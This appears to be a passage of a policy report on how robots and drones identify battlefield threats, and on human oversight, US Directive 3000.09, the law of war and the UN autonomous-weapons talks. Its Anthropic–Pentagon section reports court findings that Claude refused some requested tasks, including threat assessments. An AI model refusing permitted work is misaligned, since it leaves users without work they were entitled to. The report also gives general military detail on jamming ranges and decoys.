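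Another approach is to plant known test objects among the real ones. Adding 60 pictures of threats to the 119 flags would raise the share of threats from 16% to 44%, and would also help measure how many threats the operator misses. Experimental support is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and co-authors tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, which for a weapon could mean more attacks on harmless people.

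Planted cases may also work no better than adding a second person. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not increase the share of cancers found compared with having two people screen the images. But a small robot team may not have a second person to spare, and planting cases would then be easier to staff.

Feedback may have helped the programmers too. They resolved 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could explain some of that improvement. Since their alertness seemed to fade after a single correct task, an army would probably have to plant test objects often. It would also need to keep these objects out of the system that controls the weapons.

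A limit on how many targets a person may approve in an hour would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping. Spending two minutes on each of the 119 flags would take about four hours, compared with about 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. The limit would also sharply reduce fan-out, because the robots would wait much longer.

There is less evidence that slowing people down makes them more accurate. Wolfe and co-authors found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but they must have spent some of the extra time fixing the mistake. A time limit is most useful when the operator has something else to examine, such as a second camera angle or the intelligence behind a label.

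Armies could also choose detectors whose mistakes people can recognise. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers accepted false matches almost twice as often from one of the four algorithms as from another, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' own error rates would have missed this difference. Testing each detector with the people who will check it would cost more, but it needs no new technology.

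Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish control in advance from control in real time. A commander has more time to think before a mission but knows less about what the robots will encounter, so they recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and letting the operator adjust them during the mission. For example, a commander could decide that robots may steer around anything they label as a bomb, but that two people must examine anyone the software labels as hostile.

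## How machine threat identification performs in war

At MAGIC 2010, a robot could tell a hostile person from a civilian by the colour of their jumpsuit. In a real town, a fighter may wear ordinary clothes and a civilian may wear an old army jacket. Clothing is not conclusive evidence there, and software that relies on it will mistake some fighters for civilians and some civilians for fighters.

The organisers also showed teams the bombs in advance, whereas real bomb-makers keep changing their designs. Hew's *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare* describes triggers that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan made from washing-machine timers, doorbell buzzers and parts of toy cars. Hew cites a US military report that insurgents in Iraq had about ninety ways to set off a bomb by 2007. Insurgents also hid bombs in cars and beside roads, where a camera might show only a car or some rubble. Michigan's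 cylinder detector would have missed most of these bombs.

In the published accounts of the competition, nobody tried to deceive the robots, and the people in blue really were civilians. In Ukraine, both armies use camouflage, inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. These confuse both software and human operators, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Deception also makes past results a poor guide to future performance, because an enemy who learns which features a detector relies on can change how their equipment looks.

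The robots' cameras and radios also worked in easier conditions than they would in war. A sniper could disable a robot in the third phase, but the accounts mention no smoke or jamming. CSIS says fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary cameras, and jamming can cut the link an operator needs to check a label.

### Status and intent

Software can learn to recognise shapes and colours from pictures, but a picture may not show who somebody is or what they intend. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module, sorts objects into categories such as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. These categories describe appearance, but a soldier can drive a minivan and a family can flee in a truck. "Infantry" could include soldiers who are attacking, lying wounded or trying to surrender, although the law of war protects the last two groups.

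Distance makes it harder to tell a weapon from a tool. Suppose a drone's camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide. At one kilometre, each pixel covers about 60 centimetres. A seven-metre truck is about 12 pixels long, which may be enough to recognise it, but a one-metre rifle is less than two pixels long and looks the same as a shovel. A lens with ten times the magnification would give the rifle about 17 pixels, but the camera would cover a much smaller area. A claim that software recognises targets at one kilometre therefore means little without details of the target and the camera.

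Even a sharp picture can be ambiguous. A person lying still may be wounded or a sniper, and a raised arm may be a surrender or the start of a throw. Software can learn to recognise postures, but it also needs to consider what the person did before and what they do next.

People also find it hard to recognise surrender, but they can sometimes test their interpretation by giving orders. In summer 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots and drones controlled by a pilot miles away. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes how the soldiers raised their hands and carefully followed orders. Their obedience gave the pilot better evidence of surrender than a single photograph could. The unit's commander says this was the first time that robots and drones stormed a position and took prisoners without infantry, but Kottasová and colleagues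 describe the claim as hard to corroborate.

Some sensors provide clues to a target's status. The thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, an American reconnaissance drone used in Ukraine, can help an operator judge whether somebody drove a vehicle recently or abandoned it. But a warm engine does not show whether the people inside are soldiers.

### Why ships rely on machine identification

Navies have let machines handle every step from search to firing for decades. Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun that entered service in 1980, finds and destroys incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches it on. The American Phalanx, a similar gun, is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in five seconds, too little time for a person to study each target and approve each shot.

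Navies need automation because they have little time to react. Machine identification is reliable enough for them to use because few objects close to a ship at sea resemble an incoming missile, and there is little clutter to hide one. Radar can also measure an object's speed and direction, and something flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second is very probably an attack. Movement reveals less about the intent of a person walking towards a robot, who may be an attacker, a resident or somebody asking for help.

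Hew, a scientist at the Australian defence organisation that co-ran MAGIC, ranks armed machines by how long they work between a supervisor's interventions. This measure is close to neglect time. A radar-homing missile works alone for tens of seconds. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships works alone for minutes in its automatic mode, Phalanx for minutes to hours, and the Captor sea mine, which listens for its targets, for hours to days.

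Hew counts even a simple land mine as a robot. A mine can wait for years, but its "identification" of a threat may only be detecting that something heavy has stepped on it.

A weapon's location can make up for weak identification. Samsung's sentry gun overlooks the Korean Demilitarised Zone, where few people have any reason to be. Detecting a person there is therefore much stronger evidence of a threat than detecting one in a street, although it does not distinguish an attacker from a defector.

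Identification becomes harder as the defended area grows, because a longer-range system is more likely to share the sky with friendly aircraft. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) classes Phalanx as short-range air defence and Patriot as long-range. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Ukraine also relies on machines to identify drones and missiles by sound. Its Zvook network of microphones distinguishes helicopters, cruise missiles and several kinds of drone. It can identify drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 kilometres away. Detections usually reach the military's shared map within 12 seconds. Many Ukrainian radars stay off until Zvook raises an alert, because a radar's signal can attract an attack. When a new weapon appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect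 enough recordings to retrain the software.

CSIS gives Zvook's false-positive rate as 1.6% but does not define it. It could mean that 16 of every 1,000 alerts are false, or that 160 of every 10,000 harmless sounds cause an alert. Either rate may be acceptable for switching on a radar, which provides a further check. The same mistake is far more serious in a weapon that fires by itself because, as SIPRI points out, a false identification can lead immediately to lethal harm.

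### Ground robots

Ukraine now uses ground robots on a far larger scale than MAGIC did, but people still do most of the threat identification. The robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UA.News' *Film*, a Polish-language report.

The best example of autonomy on a supply route comes from Ukraine's Lava regiment, whose soldiers say one of their robots drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator steering it. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that they had already scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional model. Cameras and other sensors then helped the robot find its way and detect obstacles. The soldiers say this let operators pay more attention to mines and drone ambushes. Having the machine drive while people look for threats is almost the reverse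 of what MAGIC's rules encouraged.

Drone ambushes on ground robots are common. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* describes roads to the city of Kostyantynivka littered with supply robots that Russian drones had ambushed. Ukraine increasingly uses other robots, armed with machine guns, to destroy the waiting drones before they attack.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. Some robots cleared mines while others fired machine guns, but CSIS reports that people operated them by remote control. Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* recounts that robots also breached Russian obstacles in 2026 during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Lyman. Neither account describes software that recognises mines. A breaching robot may not need such software, since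 it can clear a lane by pushing aside or blowing up whatever is there.

Ryan also lists reconnaissance for soldiers and other robots among the robots' jobs in Vivaldi. Better sensors help with this, but an operator usually interprets the picture. Thermal cameras, which the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* mentions, help operators detect people at longer range. The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid makes an armed robot whose AI helps the operator identify and engage targets, according to Dagens' *Ukrainian drone takes out an entire Russian position*, which relies largely on the company's statements and gives no error rate.

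The evidence that humans identify the targets is stronger for assaults. Il Post's *L'Ucraina sta mettendo migliaia di questi robot da guerra* (2026) reports that human pilots steer the robots and decide whether to shoot. Noone's *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that in one attack north of Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad.

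Ukrainian officials claim that one armed robot held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. No soldier was at the position, but *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) makes clear that the robot was remote-controlled. Aerial drones watched the area for it. The achievement was in protecting soldiers and keeping the machine working, rather than in machine threat identification.

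The word "autonomous" causes similar confusion. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) describes a robot carrying the Buria grenade-launcher turret as driving autonomously towards Russian positions, but in the same article a manager at the turret's maker describes two operators driving it through the forest from 20 to 50 kilometres away. The turret can reportedly store data on 256 targets, but that does not mean it can recognise them.

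Using two operators for one robot takes far more people than Michigan's ratio of one operator to seven robots. In July 2025, Verkkouutiset's Finnish report *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* quoted Ukrainian captain Oleksandr Yabchanka as saying that his side had so far reduced risk rather than the number of personnel. These robots achieve MAGIC's aim of keeping soldiers out of danger, but not its other aim of having each person supervise many machines.

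Western ground robots also started with no autonomy. Hew, an Australian scientist writing around the time of MAGIC, rated SWORDS, an armed robot for infantry, as having none because a person controlled it remotely. He thought Western forces were wasting people on watching live video, which left them reacting to events. He wanted operators on the loop, planning ahead, and suggested that soldiers could adapt target-recognition software to their immediate needs. He was proposing how armies should use robots, and he tested no software.

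The United States has since put far more money into autonomy, although spending does not show what a machine can identify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the 2027 budget request was about $54 billion. It criticises the military for focusing on connecting older systems while Army units still struggle with badly fitting versions of a basic tactical map.

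### Drones that recognise or follow targets

Aerial drones have taken over more of the work of identifying threats than ground robots have. Ukrainian drones use two kinds of software that are easy to confuse. Automatic target recognition detects, classifies and tracks objects. Last-stage guidance flies the drone to a target, usually one that a person has already chosen.

In the guidance system that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS, the pilot identifies the threat and the software only has to keep track of it. The pilot finds a moving truck in zoomed-in video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, one algorithm tracks the truck, and another flies the drone. A neural network keeps adjusting the square to the truck's outline. The module costs $50 to $100 and is in serial production.

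ZIR can find and lock onto targets by itself, which gives the machine a larger part in identification. But CSIS describes recognition software in Ukraine as still mostly basic and says systems rarely find, select and attack a target entirely by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) similarly found that machine learning on drones was easiest to use for narrow, predictable tasks, such as image recognition and guidance on the final approach.

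Most of the performance figures come from people who make or use the drones.

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of most small attack drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| Success rate of highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| Success rate with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews |
| Average range of target recognition in combat | 1 km | CSIS, from interviews |
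| Range at which ZIR locks onto a target | 1 km | Manufacturer |
| ZIR's precision | About 90 cm | Manufacturer |

CSIS concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. On these figures, the improvement would be smaller for the best pilots, between 1.4 and 2.7 times. CSIS also reports that an attack can take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These counts add little separate evidence because they follow roughly from the same success rates: a 12% chance of success means about eight attempts per hit, and a 75% chance means 1.3.

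Drones with this software were rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. *Defining Autonomy*, from 2026, describes recognition and navigation aids as routine. It also reports that sending one small attack drone at a target still takes three to six people, including a pilot, somebody watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack.

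It is unclear whether any army has gone further. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Yet it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It may be using the term loosely, or mean that these drones can complete some missions alone but not reliably. The article does not report how many correct and mistaken identifications the V2U has made, which would be more useful than the label.

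### What a hit rate leaves out

None of the success rates above measures identification. Guidance software can work as intended and still steer a drone into a decoy, such as an inflatable tank.

In a hypothetical example, a drone team's software examines 100 tanks and 100 decoys. It flags 95 of the tanks and 60 of the decoys, and the team sends one drone at each flagged object. With a hit rate of 75%, the drones strike about 71 tanks and 45 decoys, so almost 40% of the hits are on decoys. Better guidance would increase the hits on both tanks and decoys but leave that share unchanged.

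CSIS's evidence on decoys is mixed. According to its summary, AI counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. But its list of current problems includes the same tricks confusing recognition software, and dense urban areas often confusing even sophisticated systems and well-trained operators. Both could be true at different times, because Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software as the enemy changes its methods, and a detector may work well until new decoys appear.

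The figures for ZIR cover range, speed and precision, but not how often it mistakes a civilian car for a military one. Its developers trained it on openly available data, so its performance in unfamiliar surroundings is especially important. The table contains no independent measurements of recognition under camouflage, smoke or bad weather.

A useful test would count misses and false alarms separately, in a place the developers had not used for training. It would include decoys, partly hidden vehicles and people with tools, and human operators would judge the same video. It would have to be fairly large, because even labelling 300 civilian vehicles without a mistake would not rule out an error rate of about 1%.

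### When the radio link fails

The strongest military argument for having machines identify more threats is that the enemy can cut the radio link between operator and robot. *Defining Autonomy* calls this link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most of them need it to navigate, identify targets and fire. Hills, buildings, distance and an army's own jammers can also break it. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

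Small Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. Suppose a drone locks onto a tank from one kilometre away and approaches at 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot has about 25 seconds to notice a mistake before the drone comes within 300 metres and loses its link. The drone then takes about 11 seconds to reach the tank. If the crew climb out and surrender during those 11 seconds, the pilot cannot stop the attack, because the human who was on the loop when the approach began is now out of it. Long-range jamming could also prevent the pilot from intervening during the first 25 seconds.

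Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which this drone would travel 55 to 85 metres. The pilot may also have limited control after lock-on. CSIS says that with VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, the pilot can make small adjustments to the drone's path if the link survives, but these might not be enough to call off an attack.

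How much of the threat identification passes to the machine depends on what it does after losing contact. A locked-on drone continues towards an object that a person chose, but the person can no longer correct a mistake. VGI-9 also has a cruise control for jamming encountered earlier in the flight. The pilot sets the height, speed and direction, the drone flies through the jammed area, and the pilot looks for a target once the link returns, so a person still identifies the threat.

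The machine takes over identification if the drone searches for targets while out of contact. ZIR's makers are pursuing missions in which a drone finds and attacks targets inside a set zone without communication. The Fourth Law hopes a pilot will eventually be able to choose a point on a map and let the drone fly there, attack and return in radio silence. A person would choose the area and the kind of target, but the software would decide which objects in that area were targets.

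Ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, according to Kirichenko, and they can stop. Stopping is safe in a warehouse but less so on a road that enemy drones are watching. The Lava regiment's supply robot can reportedly keep going if its satellite link fails. Its operators could then no longer watch for mines and ambushes through its cameras, and the reported software detects obstacles, not ambushes. The robot could therefore keep driving correctly with nobody identifying threats.

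Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so an army does not have to choose between losing them to jamming and letting them find their own targets. CEPA reports that Ukrainian companies are turning ground robots into launch points for these drones. The pilot can keep watching the target until impact, as long as the cable holds. But each drone still needs a pilot, so the cable does not let one person supervise more of them.

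## What military policy and law require of the human

US policy does not forbid a drone that flies into a jammed area, finds a target by itself and attacks it, but the Pentagon requires senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Most rules on military robots control the use of force but do not specify whether a person or a machine identifies the threat. MAGIC's rules were similar in that a person had to approve each neutralisation but teams could leave the search to software.

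A rule on identification might set a maximum error rate for a machine's labels or require a person to check them. A rule on force covers who may fire, at what, and with whose approval. Some rules cover both, usually by requiring people to verify a target before they attack it.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

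This wording does not require a person to find the target, look at a picture of it or approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and distinguished human judgment from manual control. On that reading, a commander who decides where, when and against what to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if software picks out the individual target.

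The same phrase appears in the Department of Defense's earlier version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon again did not explain "appropriate levels" in 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. A flexible standard has some advantages, since a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile cannot exercise the same control as a pilot watching a parked truck. But an officer cannot tell from the standard whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target.

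The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. The table applies these definitions to weapons described earlier, although the directive binds only the US military.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck the pilot has chosen |
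| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | The Phalanx naval gun in automatic mode |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, possibly with nobody able to intervene | A drone that searches a set zone without radio contact |

The semi-autonomous class leaves the most room for machine identification. Software in these weapons may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and rank the selected ones, as long as the operator decides which ones to select. If Michigan's robots had carried real weapons, their system would probably have belonged in this class. A system whose operator accepted every label after a two-second glance would probably belong there too, because the classification depends on who holds the decision, not on how much that person contributes to it.

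An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but a general type of tank does not count as a specific target group. A drone whose pilot tells it to attack any tank of a certain model therefore does not count as semi-autonomous.

A Pentagon official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The revision added the department's 2020 principles on AI ethics and a working group to support reviews. It also dropped, without replacing it, a 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform be unable to choose new targets if its radio link failed. However, a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and normally need the senior review.

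### The review and its exemptions

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

The officials check that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request operator input. They also check how its target selection method accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to interfere. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs a new review.

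These requirements cover identification, since a weapon that mistakes civilian cars for military ones should fail them. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the reviewers have to decide what is acceptable.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or very large attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment) as targets. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets is not exempt, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need under both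 versions, according to Breaking Defense.

The exemption for defensive weapons applies only if their targets are equipment, but equipment can have people inside. An aircraft is presumably materiel whether or not it carries a crew, so Patriot batteries defending a base against missiles appear to qualify. Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003, partly because of misidentification. An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary testing and legal review, but the three officials do not have to examine its detector.

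Outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the revised process, so the public does not know whether reviewers have ever rejected one.

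### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it.

The memorandum gives few indications of what the update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition even if that person approved nothing in advance.

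A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what protections would apply if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) takes a narrower view of the directive's problems, arguing that its definitions need updating because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

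A separate change to US targeting doctrine, the military's procedures for choosing what to attack, bears more directly on identification. The military approved the change in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future foresees a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or, in this report's terms, from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them.

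The Pentagon responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that Directive 3000.09 requires an operator to always be in the loop. The directive's public text contains no such rule. It defines weapons that attack without further operator input once someone has activated them, and permits them under certain conditions. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, but that person need not approve each target.

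### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to require human control through its contract. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

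Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on a conservative site. The Pentagon had a different worry about reliability, that Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation.

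After negotiations failed, Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by its contractors on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic over one designation, under a law that concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to PJ Media, the law in that case is broader and covers anyone capable of disrupting a system's operation, whatever their motive.

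MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's reasoning that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had already stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also cited a disagreement between Anthropic and the department over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not meant the law for a US company that was open about its safety restrictions.

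Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering a further appeal. The court delayed the ruling's effect, and Lin's decision against the government still stood.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude can identify targets reliably or whether the law requires a person to select them. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons also applied to selecting and attacking targets together, so it would not obviously have prevented Claude from labelling objects for an analyst who then made the decision. However, PJ Media reports that Claude refused some requests about threat assessments. Restrictions trained into a model can therefore affect identification even when a person keeps control of the weapon, and for a commander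 relying on the model to flag threats, a refusal has much the same effect as a missed threat.

Trump's June memorandum makes it harder for suppliers to set such limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a military AI system, and must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Any requirement that a person approve targets will now have to come from the military's own rules or from the law.

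### What the law of war requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. They may attack combatants, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering, or who is wounded and no longer fighting. They must also avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

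The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if that person's status is in doubt. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that it has a legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to take feasible precautions.

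"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. If a drone can circle for another minute without danger, its pilot should probably take a second look, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile may not have time to.

Article 57 imposes a duty to verify the identity of targets only when someone is planning an attack. An army that mislabelled everyone in a town as hostile would not breach the article if it never used the labels to decide on an attack.

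Lawyers disagree about whether a machine's label can satisfy the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. On one reading, software is an instrument like radar or binoculars. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual supports this view, because it treats distinction and proportionality as obligations on people and does not require weapons to make legal judgments. A commander could therefore rely on a detector that had performed well enough in similar conditions. If the detector made fewer mistakes than soldiers, the duty might require the commander to use it.

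A difficulty with this reading is that a commander has to know whether the street ahead is similar to the places where testers measured the detector's error rate.

Others think verification requires a person to assess the particular target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, warns that this makes the weapon's effects hard to predict and limit. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

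Under this reading, human approval can still be inadequate. An operator who sees only the word "hostile" has no evidence to check it against. An automatic weapon used where mistakes are very unlikely would satisfy Article 57 better than a person who approves unreliable labels without evidence.

The treaty's wording partly supports both sides. It places the duty on people but does not specify how they must gather information, so it does not rule out machine identification. But it also requires them to do everything feasible, and relying on a machine's label alone will rarely meet that standard when the target is a person in a town and someone has time to look. Machine identification is easiest to justify when the target is a missile approaching a ship.

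Article 57 requires precautions in choosing the means of attack. A commander who sent a weapon that would lose contact, but could have used a supervised one without much disadvantage, may therefore have broken the law, even if jamming had cut the radio link and made a human check infeasible by the time of the attack.

### Australia, Britain and the Red Cross

Australia, which co-sponsored MAGIC, spreads control across a weapon's whole life, so no single stage has to provide all of it. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, it described a "system of control" that begins with the legal framework and continues through design, testing, legal review, training, orders for a particular operation and evaluation after use.

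Requiring human control at every stage, from development to use, suits identification fairly well, because many labelling errors begin long before the battle. If developers trained a detector on too few pictures of civilian vans, an operator with a stop button can catch some of its mistakes but can't correct the cause. However, people at each stage may rely on those at another to find the problem. An army could also meet the requirements at every stage without anyone looking at the individual target.

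The British position is similar but puts more emphasis on how weapons are used. In its 2022 policy on defence AI, the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean real-time supervision, or limits that people set beforehand on the weapon's operation. Like the American phrase, it makes the required amount of human work depend on the situation. A person need not confirm each label if people have adequately controlled the weapon in some other way.

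The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed firmer limits in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, the number of attacks and the situations in which they are used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. Operators would also have to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

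The difference is clearest for a sentry gun that detects and shoots people automatically, which the ICRC would ban wherever it stood. The Australian and British policies contain no such ban, so the two countries would have to examine the controls, the location and the gun's ability to recognise surrender. All three could accept a naval gun that shoots down missiles under supervision.

The ICRC's proposed ban concerns weapons that select their own targets and apply force without human intervention. It would not cover a drone pilot who chooses a person on a screen as a target, even if software has drawn a box around the person and suggested that they are hostile. The proposal therefore does little to control software that suggests targets to a human.

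### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

Anews reports that an expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the November 2026 review conference, without deciding whether it would be binding. A 2025 draft from the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as limits on targets, duration and area. The draft covered combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. The group kept revising the text in 2026, so the final wording may differ.

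The combination of "judgement" and "control" reflects an old disagreement. The United States has long preferred "judgment", the term its directive uses, because a commander can exercise it before the attack. Many supporters of a treaty want control that also lets a person understand and stop the weapon during the attack. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

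Around 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukrainian companies are nevertheless developing drones that find their own targets.

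The Geneva conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and that negotiators spent hours arguing over a few words. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that the expert group instead has two years to draw up an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and recommend its legal status.

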